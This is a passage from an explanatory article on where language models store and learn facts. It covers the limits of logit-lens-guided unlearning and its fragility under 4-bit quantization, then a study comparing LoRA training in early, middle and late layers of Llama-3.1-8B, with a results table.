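None of this shows that the chosen layer stores the fact. The logit lens finds the first layer where the state reliably points towards the answer's row in the output table, and the loss removes that same alignment, so the two would work well together wherever the fact was stored. Training can also change any layer up to the chosen one, so we can't tell from a success which of them held the fact.

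The change may also be fragile. Storing the weights with only four bits each lowered TULIP's forget quality from 0.89 to 0.30, below LUNAR's 0.45. Kim and colleagues suspect that TULIP's change, which affects a single direction, is too narrow to persist after such coarse rounding.

### Where is new material easiest to learn?

Another way to study location is to restrict where a model can learn. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B five kinds of material using LoRA, which adds small trainable tables to a network and leaves its original weights unchanged. They placed these tables in eight early, middle or late layers, or in all 32. They tested whether the model had learned the material, whether it could apply it in new contexts, and whether it wrongly applied it to similar-looking questions.

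The table compares training in all layers with training in the region that gave the best or most balanced results for each kind of material.

| Material | Region | Learned, that region | Learned, all layers | Applied in new contexts, that region | Applied in new contexts, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word for a known concept | early | 97.2% | 99.7% | 40.6% | 84.9% |
| New fact | late | 52.1% | 89.6% | 63.1% | 82.0% |
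| Rule for when to respond in a certain way | middle | 88.0% | 94.0% | 90.4% | 94.2% |
| Cause and effect | middle | 98.5% | 100% | 68.0% | 80.2% |
| Multi-step procedure | middle | 75.6% | 82.7% | 62.4% | 68.7% |

Training only some of the layers reduced learning most for facts. Even when only the late layers were trained, the model learned just about half of the facts, and with only the early layers it learned about a third. Training all layers usually gave the best results, but it also made the model apply new words and facts too widely. After training all layers, the model correctly avoided applying new words in 39.7% of the similar-looking questions, compared with 68.0% after training only the early layers. The main patterns persisted when each option had about the same number of trainable weights.

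The advantage of late layers for facts need not conflict with Guo and colleagues' success in the earlier lookup blocks, because Guo and colleagues replaced facts that the model already knew, while this experiment added new ones. It may be easier to attach a new answer to a question in late layers, which are close to the output, even if facts from pretraining are stored elsewhere. Ramnauth and Scassellati caution against reading their results as evidence that each kind of learning has its own module.

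They repeated the experiment with four other models. In all five models, late layers were better than early ones at supporting the use of facts in new contexts. But overall, differences between models explained 34.2% of the variation in the results, more than the 25.0% explained by the kind of material, so a region that works well in one model may be a poor choice in another.
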